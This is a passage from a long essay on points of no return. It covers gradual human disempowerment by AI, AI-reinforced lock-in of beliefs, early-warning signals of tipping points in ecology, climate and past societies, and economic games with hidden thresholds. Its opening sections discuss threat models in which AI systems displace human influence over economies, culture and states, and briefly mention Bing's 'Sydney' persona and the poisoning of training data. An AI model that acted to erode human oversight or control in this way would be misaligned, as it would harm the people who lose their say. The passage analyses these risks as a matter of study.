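In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI does most of the work, wages will shrink as a share of national income, and the people who spend them will have less influence. Firms that insist on having humans make decisions will lose to faster competitors that don't.

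Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them. Once AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea may no longer need human followers to survive. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and unrelated models could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

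States have extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and loyal soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, so their rulers can buy the support of a small elite and ignore everyone else. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police might find it even easier to ignore its citizens. Its machines might obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

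Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or the government does. Bostrom's hobbyists are in this position when their share has fallen to 1%. In the absolute form, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another moves the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, for example, those people still lack the bargaining power they had as taxpayers, and the government now has power over them. Companies can meanwhile use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which brings them more profits.

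### Where the claim of permanence comes from

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" and "global and permanent". They support this by describing how each means of correction could fail: strikes could become ineffective, voters could be unable to follow what the government's AI systems are doing, and police could stop protesters in advance. They don't calculate when this would happen, and their research questions include the thresholds beyond which people could no longer recover their influence.

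A simple invented equation shows why the links between systems matter. Let h be human influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (full control), and let p be the pressure to replace people with AI:

dh/dt = h(1 − h) − p

The first term reflects the assumption that people use the influence they still have, h, to win back what they have lost, 1 − h. If p is 0.16, influence settles at 0.8 unless something pushes it below 0.2, in which case it falls to zero. If p rises above 0.25, influence falls toward zero from any level. Bringing p back to 0.16 then prevents the loss only if people do it before h falls below 0.2.

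Now suppose people could restore their influence without using what they had left, for example because a separate institution always did it for them. The first term would be 1 − h, and with p at 0.16 influence would return to 0.84 from any level. The case for permanence therefore depends on whether every means of correction needs the same influence that people are losing. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think many of them do. Their historical examples, such as oil states, show that governments can become less accountable, but not that anyone has lost influence permanently.

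*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers two useful measures for separating these claims. H<sub>agency</sub> is how much meaningful influence people have at a given time, and Q<sub>agency</sub> is the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently once a hazardous process has begun. A society that has delegated nearly everything but can take it back might have a low H<sub>agency</sub>. A low Q<sub>agency</sub> means a high risk of permanent loss, but it doesn't prove that the loss has happened. Proving that requires explaining why no realistic way of restoring people's influence remains.

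In the equation above, human influence of 0.3 recovers under a pressure of 0.16, whereas influence of 0.6 falls toward zero under a pressure of 0.3. A survey of how many decisions people still make would therefore be a poor guide to whether they had passed a point of no return.

### Eroded resilience and a final shock

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anything breaking down. By contrast, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis in which many smaller AI-related harms weaken society until some event causes a collapse that everyone would notice and from which society can't recover. She distinguishes this from the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe abruptly.

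Her example is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. In a healthier world this might have caused a month of disruption, but here markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

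The final shock in such a catastrophe has a clear date, but the point of no return is harder to place. Suppose society's resilience halves every 20 years, and each halving doubles the yearly chance of a shock too large to survive, from 0.1% at the start to 0.8% after 60 years. Society could still rebuild its resilience in year 60 and avoid collapse. On these assumptions, the point of no return may come only with the shock, though most of the damage that made the shock fatal happened earlier.

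Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies have recovered from collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That explains how a collapse could become worldwide, but not why the survivors would fail to rebuild over the next thousand years. For the collapse to count as permanent, her scenario must also include one of the lasting obstacles to recovery, such as a ruined climate.

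Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk in a way that leaves room for both kinds of process:

P(existential outcome) = p<sub>cat</sub>(1 − Q<sub>cat</sub>) + p<sub>gradual</sub>

Here p<sub>cat</sub> is the chance of an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and Q<sub>cat</sub> is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if such a catastrophe happens. The chance of a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe is p<sub>gradual</sub>, a name added here for their second term. If these were 10%, 90% and 3%, the total chance of a permanent outcome would be 4%, and counting only catastrophes would miss the three quarters of it that comes from the gradual route.

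### Would people let it happen?

Both accounts describe how decline reinforces itself but include much less about how people might resist it. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that they omit conflict, resistance and the negative feedback that could slow or reverse the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike over the use of AI, and some activists have tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

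He also doubts that the loss would be global. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws, welfare systems and attitudes to AI, so the technology will probably spread at different speeds and have different effects in each. If one region kept human control, it could show the others how to do the same, or help them restore it.

Resistance can be added to the earlier equation as a constant s, which doesn't depend on how much influence people still have:

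dh/dt = (h + s)(1 − h) − p

With p at 0.16 and s at 0.05, the level below which influence slides to zero falls from 0.2 to about 0.13. If s is greater than 0.16, there is no such level, and people recover even after losing all their influence. The disagreement is then about whether people who have lost nearly everything can still resist. Kulveit and colleagues think automated surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective. In this model, that would mean s falls close to zero.

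Jedlička is right that neither account justifies treating the outcome as inevitable. But his precedents show that people resist new technology but not that resistance succeeds, and he acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddite and Swing revolts were often short-lived. Resistance can also make things worse, as the riots do in Kasirzadeh's scenario. His point about regional differences is stronger, provided that slower regions can survive economic and military competition with faster ones. Bostrom's argument that a single country can't opt out of competition gives some reason to doubt this.

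### Beliefs that come back as evidence

People resist only if they think something is wrong, and AI might also affect what they think. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people and repeat them to users, whose words then train the next models. Users may treat a model's answer as independent evidence when it partly repeats their own opinions.

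In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps taking new measurements, which contain random errors. The adviser gives each person's belief a weight λ<sub>1</sub>, and each person gives the adviser's belief a weight λ<sub>2</sub>. The group never settles on the true value if

(N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it goes from the people to the adviser and back. When this factor is above 1, echoes of the earliest measurements grow exponentially and drown out new ones. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1. When Qiu and colleagues simulated the model, the group found the truth with the factor at 0.9, but at 1.1 all 15 runs settled confidently on a wrong answer.

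The threshold is sharp, but the wrong answer may be only slightly off. It depends mainly on everyone's early measurements, whose average will usually be close to the truth if their errors are independent. The danger is greater when everyone's early evidence is biased in the same way. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people may trust an adviser less when it draws on a larger crowd, and that fact-checking works against the feedback loop.

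In one experiment, a small language model played 100 people who discussed four topics from an online debating forum with an adviser that could see everyone's views. On every topic, the group started with a range of opinions and converged on one near an extreme. But the simulated people received no new evidence from outside, and the experimenters had told them how much to trust the adviser.

The real-world data are harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and early GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in the users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend on their main measure turned downward at each of the three model updates they could test.

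The hypothesis predicts these drops, but other things may have changed at the same time, and the researchers say they aren't certain why the drops happened. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. A narrower range of messages also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs have become fixed.

Even in the mathematical model, the false belief lasts only as long as the trust that supports it. If people trusted the adviser less and the factor fell from 1.1 to 0.9, the old echoes would fade by 10% on each round trip, and new measurements would eventually correct the group's belief. This kind of lock-in is therefore easier to escape than the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, provided that people keep making their own measurements. If they left the measuring to the adviser too, they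 would have no way to correct the false belief.

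## Whether the point can be seen before it is reached

People who keep making their own measurements might hope to see a point of no return coming. The best-developed method, used by ecologists and climate scientists, is to look for early-warning signals, which are statistical changes that may precede a tipping threshold.

### Slower recovery near a threshold

A system in a stable state returns to it after a small disturbance. Near some thresholds it returns more slowly, which researchers call critical slowing down. If y is the system's distance from its stable state, then for small disturbances

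dy/dt = λy + random shocks

The recovery rate λ is negative, and disturbances fade more slowly the closer it is to zero. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives formulas for the two effects that researchers usually measure:

autocorrelation = e<sup>λτ</sup>

variance = −σ²/(2λ)

Autocorrelation measures how closely the system's state resembles its state a time τ earlier. Variance measures how widely the state swings under shocks of strength σ. Both rise near the threshold because the effect of each shock is still fading when the next one arrives.

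For example, *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) derives the recovery rate λ = 1 − 3x² for the equation that illustrated hysteresis earlier, dx/dt = x − x³ + c. Here x is the position of the good state, which vanishes when outside conditions, c, fall to about −0.385.

| Conditions (c) | Good state (x) | Recovery rate (λ) | Time for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation after one unit of time | Variance, compared with c = 0 |
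|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | −1.32 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 1.5 times |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | −0.86 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 2.3 times |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −0.19 | 3.7 | 0.83 | 10.5 times |

Most of the rise in autocorrelation comes very late. Suppose one unit of time is a year, and researchers compare a 50-year record from when c was 0 with another from when it was −0.3, more than three quarters of the way to the threshold. Autocorrelation should be 0.29 higher in the later record, but the typical chance error in that difference is about 0.19. Even with a century of perfect annual data, the researchers could not be sure that autocorrelation had risen.

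### Collapses without warnings, and warnings without collapses

The method works mainly when conditions slowly push a system towards a threshold while it stays close to its stable state. A large shock can cause a collapse without the system's recovery slowing first. Pálinkás and Hufnagel (2021), in *Distinctive patterns and signals at major environmental events and collapse zone boundaries*, found no rise in autocorrelation before the collapse that followed an asteroid impact. An unlucky run of small shocks can also push a system out of a stable state that has not weakened.

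Rapid change can also delay the warning until after the threshold has been crossed. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) simulated 10,000 runs of a simple system as conditions moved quickly past its threshold. Variance and autocorrelation rose sharply just before the system tipped, long after it had crossed the threshold. The signal was also much weaker when he estimated it from a single run, which is all that anyone observing a real system has. Such a late warning might still be useful if the system can survive an overshoot. But some systems tip before they reach the threshold, because their stable state moves faster than they can follow.

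The civilization losing one percent a year may give no signal for the simpler reason that its capacity isn't returning to any stable level, so there is no recovery to slow down. Van Zalinge and colleagues used climate models to show that a system without a tipping threshold can still have a point of no return, but people could find its date only by calculating what the available remedies would achieve.

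The signals can also appear when nothing is about to collapse. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that variance and autocorrelation can rise in a purely linear system, which has no threshold, if the random shocks change. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals without ever tipping.

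How much a warning signal should worry anyone depends on how common collapse is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 societies are within a century of collapse, and the signal appears in 80% of those and 20% of the others. It would appear in 40 societies that will soon collapse and 190 that won't, so a society with the signal has only a 17% chance of collapsing within a century. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) applies the same reasoning to honey bees. It examines whether this slowing distinguishes colonies that later collapse from those that survive, and concludes that beekeepers could not act on it.

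A government could reduce false alarms by demanding a stronger signal, but it would then miss more collapses. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends measuring this trade-off before relying on any signal, and finds that simple measures such as variance can be unreliable even in the best case.

### Europe's first farmers

The method can be tested on people by studying societies that collapsed long ago. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016) describes how Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan tried it on Neolithic Europe. They estimated population trends between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago by adding up the radiocarbon dates of archaeological samples, reasoning that more people leave more charcoal, bones and other remains. In seven of nine regions, autocorrelation and variance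 both rose before the population collapsed. Their simulations suggested that sampling bias and dating errors were unlikely to explain these increases.

In the Paris Basin, the population grew fairly steadily for more than 1,200 years and then crashed about 6,225 years ago. IFLScience reports that Downey found warning signs there from 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, or 575 and 75 years before the crash. Even if both signs were genuine, someone who detected the first could not have known whether the crash would come within their lifetime or twenty generations later.

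Archaeologists disagree about the data. *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025) calls adding up radiocarbon dates in this way statistically invalid, but *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports that the totals match changes in the proportion of young people buried in cemeteries. This match is good evidence that the totals follow large booms and busts, but weaker support for Downey's test, which depends on the small fluctuations around the trend.

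A second problem is that Downey and his colleagues already knew these populations had collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare this kind of test to a 1968 California criminal case. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might have matched too, and the state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

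Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. They kept the environment constant, so the populations were never approaching the kind of threshold that early warning signals are meant to detect, but 266 of them collapsed by chance. Boettiger and Hastings cut off each of these records just before the population reached the critical size, and many still showed rising variance and autocorrelation. To get that low by chance, a population has to take an unusual number of downward steps close together, which looks like slow recovery on a graph.

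These signals would have been useless as forecasts, because whenever one appeared, the population was still more likely to recover than to collapse. The sample did not include the records of populations that recovered. Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many copies of the same system, which nobody can run on civilizations.

Even if Downey's signals were real, the collapses that followed them were not permanent. According to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, Neolithic populations boomed and crashed repeatedly while the overall trend was upward. On Bostrom's view of permanence, these collapses were setbacks, and the signals would not have distinguished them from a final decline.

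### Tree rings and the Pueblo

The Pueblo peoples of the southwestern United States left a much more precise record. Tree rings in the timbers of their buildings often show the exact year the tree was cut. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) counted the trees cut each year over eight centuries. They reasoned that people who had lost confidence in their way of life would build less regularly.

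The record includes five transformations, in which building stopped or dropped sharply and, in most cases, people then adopted new settlement patterns, architecture and pottery. Scheffer and colleagues removed the long-term trend and measured autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, usually of 60 years. Both rose before four of the five transformations. Using 1,000 randomised versions of the record, they estimated the probability of such a set of rising autocorrelations occurring by chance at 0.0038. Drought alone could not explain the pattern, because conditions for growing maize had been just as bad at other times without a collapse following.

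The exception was the last transformation, in the late 1200s, the only one in which the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region. The indicators moved erratically in the decades before it, so the method failed. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that the record for this period may be too short, or that drought and outside pressure were to blame.

Every period in the study ended in a transformation, so it can't show how often the signals appear without one. The probability of 0.0038 doesn't solve this, because it comes from comparing the record with random numbers, not with Pueblo societies that carried on as before. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) offers a more useful comparison between two parts of the same region. Variance rose before the drastic transformation at Mesa Verde, but also before a milder one among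 the Zuni. Rising variance may therefore show that a society is about to change without showing whether the change will be a disaster.

### Dating a collapse in the Atlantic

The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, is a better test of whether anyone can predict when a system will cross a threshold, because it obeys known physics and oceanographers have measured it directly for about 20 years. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used North Atlantic surface temperatures since 1870 as an indirect record of the circulation's strength. They fitted a simple model with a tipping threshold to this record and extrapolated. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095.

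*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to other temperature datasets, which fill the gaps in early measurements differently, and to other ways of inferring the circulation's strength from temperature. The predicted dates ran from the 2000s to beyond 4700, and some calculations gave no date. With uncertainty in the observations included, the range was from 2050 to infinity.

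They also tried the method on simulated data from a system that could not tip, and it predicted a collapse date every time. This is a serious objection to the Ditlevsens' forecast, because its narrow range assumes that the real system can tip, which is in doubt. The method also assumes that conditions will keep worsening at a steady pace, and cuts in emissions would change that pace.

Ben-Yami and colleagues think the circulation has become less stable, because they find that its recovery from disturbances has slowed significantly even after allowing for errors in the data. Detecting a loss of stability is easier than dating a collapse because it requires no assumption about whether a threshold exists or how far away it is.

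Other research suggests that people might have to watch for centuries before they could rely on the signals. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, got up to 250 years' warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. In *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), the usual indicators did no better than chance 200 years before a simulated collapse. Until shortly before the collapse, runs in which the circulation tipped looked much like runs in which it didn't.

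A signal based on physics might work better than one based on statistics. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC). They found that the amount of fresh water it carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary reaches a minimum before the collapse. From estimates for the real ocean, they concluded that the circulation is on its way to tipping. Such a signal is easier to trust because it is tied to the process that causes the collapse, but it depends on the model representing that process correctly.

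A system's recovery from disturbances slows in much the same way before a total collapse as before a minor rearrangement, and telling which is coming requires a detailed model of the system. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, since the appeal of statistical signals is that they seem to need no such model.

Recent studies have not settled whether a tipping point in the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) can be seen in advance. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports signs that the circulation is nearing one, whereas *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) finds no sign that it has weakened so far. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* reports two episodes of instability recorded in shells, and the circulation did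 not collapse after the earlier one. Research from Utrecht University, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), suggests that whether the circulation collapses could depend on how fast the Earth warms, so there may be no fixed temperature to look for.

In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the Atlantic's circulation. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that it will weaken as the climate warms, and that statistical early warnings are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. The experts disagreed about whether it has already weakened and whether realistic warming could push it past a tipping point.

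### Why a decline looks normal from inside

People often can't see that life is getting worse, so they may need statistics to detect it. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described one reason, which he called the shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks are smaller, and it treats those smaller stocks as normal.

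Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found the same thing among fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California, in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young ones did, and some had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.

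In the one-percent decline, someone who compares the present with five years ago sees a loss of 4.9%, whether in year 5 or in year 200, when 87% of the original capacity has gone. A 60-year-old who remembers being ten sees a loss of about 40%, which is much harder to ignore, but younger people may dismiss such memories as nostalgia.

People seem to judge whether the temperature is normal by comparing it with the weather two to eight years earlier. Frances Moore and colleagues inferred this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019) from more than two billion social media posts from the United States. They compared how often people in each county mentioned the weather with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year. People remarked on unusual temperatures at first, but stopped after a few years of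 similar ones.

The posts still became more negative in extreme temperatures, even where people had stopped mentioning the weather, so people hadn't adapted to the heat or cold. This suggests that in a slow decline, people could go on suffering from a loss long after they had stopped talking about it, and a loss that nobody talks about is unlikely to become a political issue. The evidence covers only a few years of one country's social media, though, and people may remember a lost job or a closed hospital for much longer than unusual weather.

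The way data are presented also affects how people judge gradual change. Grace Liu and colleagues, in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), showed some people a graph of a town's winter temperatures and others a record of whether its lake had frozen each year. Both reflected the same warming, but across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be 0.4 standard deviations greater. Follow-up experiments suggested that this was because the lake record gave the impression of a sudden shift.

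A government that wanted its citizens to notice a slow decline might report whether every town still had a working hospital, and not just average spending on health. A yes-or-no measure like this can make a gradual decline look sudden. People who see the apparent shift may start to care about the problem, but they may also believe that it began, or became irreversible, on a date when nothing special happened.

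Sometimes there is no loss to notice until very late. *The Invisible Cliff* models farmers who settle empty land. They live comfortably while their numbers grow, then quickly become hungry and stay hungry. The population has few ways to detect the coming hunger more than several generations ahead, because until then each generation lives about as well as the last.

### When Rome fell

The fall of the western Roman Empire is the most familiar slow decline in history, and most schoolbooks give it a date, 476. In that year the general Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus, the last emperor to rule in Italy. Historians have proposed many others:

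| Date | Event | Why it might be the end | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 378 | Goths kill the emperor Valens and much of his army at Adrianople | The Goths stayed inside the empire with their own army | The eastern half, whose army it was, survived |
| 410 | Visigoths sack Rome | No foreign enemy had taken the city for 800 years | The court was in Ravenna and went on ruling |
| 439 | Vandals take Carthage | The west lost its richest source of taxes | A reconquest still seemed possible |
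| 468 | A great fleet fails to retake Africa | The west could no longer hope to pay for a large army | Eastern armies retook Africa in the 530s |
| 476 | Odoacer deposes Romulus Augustulus | Italy had no emperor of its own afterwards | The eastern court still recognised an earlier emperor, Julius Nepos, who lived until 480 |
| 1453 | Ottomans take Constantinople | The last Roman emperor died | The west had been gone for nearly a thousand years |

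In *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), the historian Peter Heather treats the expedition of 468 as the west's last real chance. This is close to a point of no return in the sense used here, because it depends on what anyone could still do, but its date also depends on whose help counts. The western court could not have recovered Africa alone after 468, yet the eastern emperor Justinian retook it in the 530s and then fought for two decades to regain Italy. The war left much of Italy in ruins and the Lombards soon took a large part of it, so regaining the territory did not restore the empire to what it had been.

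Contemporaries were no better at recognising the end. When the Visigoths sacked Rome in 410, Jerome wrote from Bethlehem as if the whole world had perished with the city. Seven years later the poet Rutilius Namatianus, who sailed home to Gaul because the roads were in ruins, wrote that Rome would rise again as it had after earlier defeats. Jerome had declared the end too early. Rutilius was wrong to expect a recovery, although his view was reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

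The events of 476 caused little stir at the time. Odoacer sent the imperial robes to Constantinople, and the Senate's envoys said that one emperor was enough for both halves of the empire. In Italy, the Senate kept meeting and the courts kept using Roman law. Marcellinus, a chronicler in Constantinople about 40 years later, is one of the earliest surviving writers to say that the western empire had ended in 476. Brian Croke's *A.D. 476: The Manufacture of a Turning Point* (1983) therefore treats the date's importance as a later construction. Nobody had hidden the loss, but as in Greaves's example of a secret lock-in, people learned of it long after it had happened.

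The year 476 probably caught on as the date of the western Roman Empire's fall because it reduces a gradual process to a yes-or-no question, whether Italy had an emperor. Tax revenue, army strength and long-distance trade had already been falling for decades, at different rates in different provinces, when Italy lost its emperor that year.

Knowing the outcome also makes it look more likely than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Those who weren't told who had won gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read the same account but were told that the British had won gave it 57%.

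Historians who study only Rome's final century can also make the mistake that Boettiger and Hastings described, because they leave out similar crises that the empire survived. In 260 the Persians captured the emperor Valerian. Gaul, Britain and Spain broke away under a rival emperor, and Palmyra later took much of the east. A Roman at that time had at least as much reason to despair as Jerome did in 410. Historians might now date Rome's fall to 260 if the emperor Aurelian had failed to reunite the empire, but he had done so by 274, and it held together for more than a century.

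## Deciding when the point is unknown

Governments have to act before historians can identify the point of no return. If the warning signs are as unreliable as those for the Atlantic circulation, governments won't know whether that point is decades away or already past. Economists have studied how long a single decision-maker should wait for better information, and whether many decision-makers can cooperate to avoid a threshold they cannot locate.

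### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers how much wild land a society should develop when nobody knows what the land will be worth undeveloped. The society can develop preserved land later, but it can't turn developed land back into wilderness. If it expects to learn more, preservation therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

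Suppose a declining civilization has one college left that trains turbine engineers. It costs 10 units to run for a decade. If it closes, its teachers will leave and it can never reopen. There is a 30% chance that recovery will depend on the college in 20 years, in which case having it then will be worth 60 units. Otherwise it will be worth nothing.

If the government has to decide now for the whole 20 years, keeping the college costs 20 and brings an expected benefit of 18. Closing it is better by 2. But suppose researchers will know after ten years whether the college is needed. The government can pay for the first decade and then pay for the second only if the answer is yes. The expected value of keeping the college open is now

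−10 + 0.3 × (60 − 10) = 5

The government should therefore keep the college open, even though it will probably turn out to be useless. The chance to learn raises the value of keeping it from −2 to 5, so the quasi-option value is 7. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the option value used in investment theory, which measures the net gain from preservation once people can learn. That net gain is 5 here, which is the most the government should pay on top of the running costs.

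### When waiting closes the option

In a slow decline, postponing a decision usually lets the losses continue. Waiting looks safe in the college example because the government preserves its options by postponing.

Suppose a reform programme costs 20 whenever it begins. There is a 50% chance that the decline will end by itself and the programme will be wasted. Otherwise, people will lose 60 unless they reform in time. A decade of research would show which kind of decline it is, but if it is the serious kind, there is a probability q that it will pass the point of no return during that decade. Acting now costs 20, and waiting costs on average

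0.5 × [20(1 − q) + 60q] = 10 + 20q

If the loss from crossing the point is 60, waiting is better on average as long as q, the chance of crossing it, is below 50%. That threshold falls to about 3.4% if the loss is 600, and to about 0.33% if it is 6,000. When the possible loss is most of humanity's future, even a very small chance of crossing the point is a good reason to start now rather than wait.

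The same reasoning could justify almost any programme, so the drawbacks of acting need equal scrutiny. The OECD notes that policy costs can also be irreversible, as when people invest in fishing fleets that have no other use. If the government could recover half the cost of an unnecessary programme, acting now would cost 15 on average and, with a loss of 60, would be worthwhile once q exceeded 25%. A reform that might itself do permanent harm, such as setting up an authoritarian world government, risks a second irreversible loss, which must be weighed against the first.

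Waiting also makes sense only if people learn something in time to act on it. Some signals, like the one Boulton and colleagues studied, take centuries of monitoring to detect. A government that waited ten years for such a signal would take on the risk of delay and learn almost nothing.

### Ten players and a hidden threshold

The discussion so far has assumed a single decision-maker. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when people share the cost of avoiding a threshold. They had 500 students in Germany play a game for real money in groups of ten.

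Each player had €31 and could spend €11 of it on poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid €0.05 to every player. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

When players knew that the threshold was 150, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Each player finished with €32.50 if everyone bought that many, and with €16 if nobody bought any. In the other treatments, players knew only the threshold's range, and a computerized spinning wheel chose the number after they had bought their chips. Ten groups played each treatment.

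| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none for certain; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The average threshold was 150 in every version, yet cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20. To see why, consider a player deciding whether to buy the last chip that would make the group completely safe. If the range is w chips wide, that chip removes a 1/w chance of losing €15. It costs €1 and pays the player back €0.05, so a self-interested player buys it only if

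15/w ≥ 0.95

This holds when w is at most about 15.8. The chip saves the player €1.50 on average with a range of 10, but only €0.75 with a range of 20, which is less than it costs. Even then, it saves the ten players €7.50 in total, so they would all be better off if everyone paid, but each would do even better by letting the others pay.

Uncertainty about the damage doesn't have this effect. If the threshold is known to be 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the player who buys the 150th chip still prevents the whole loss, so the chip is well worth buying at €1. An earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), found that cooperation survived uncertainty about the impact of crossing a threshold. Barrett wrote that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when the threshold is known. This enforcement weakens if the threshold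 is hidden, because players can't tell whose missing chip would trigger the loss.

Under the formula, cooperation is possible over a wider range when the people making the decision expect to lose more. If each player stood to lose €150, the limit would be about 158 chips instead of 15.8. This doesn't help a declining civilization much if the ruin will come in 200 years, because a selfish generation then has almost nothing at stake and can't exchange pledges with the generations that do.

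A hidden threshold encourages more effort than no threshold. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups bought an average of 49 chips when there was no threshold, 77 when they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, and 151 when they knew it was 150. The extra chips had some value, since each one paid every player €0.05, but 77 was too few to meet even the lowest possible threshold.

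Better information during the game might restore cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of six played for ten rounds, and each player had $40. If a group's contributions fell short of a threshold, everyone in it lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these groups received a more precise estimate before round 6.

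| What the group knew after round 5 | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| The threshold was $120 | 90% |
| It was between $108 and $132 | 70% |
| It was between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| It was between $0 and $240 | 30% |

The most precise warning significantly increased contributions in the later rounds. However, each treatment had only ten groups, so the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received this warning reached $132, the total needed for complete safety, which came to $22 a player.

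Real warnings are unlikely to be that precise. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation between 1.4°C and 8°C of warming. Nobody has even that wide a range for a civilization's point of no return.

### Margins, tripwires and proportional effort

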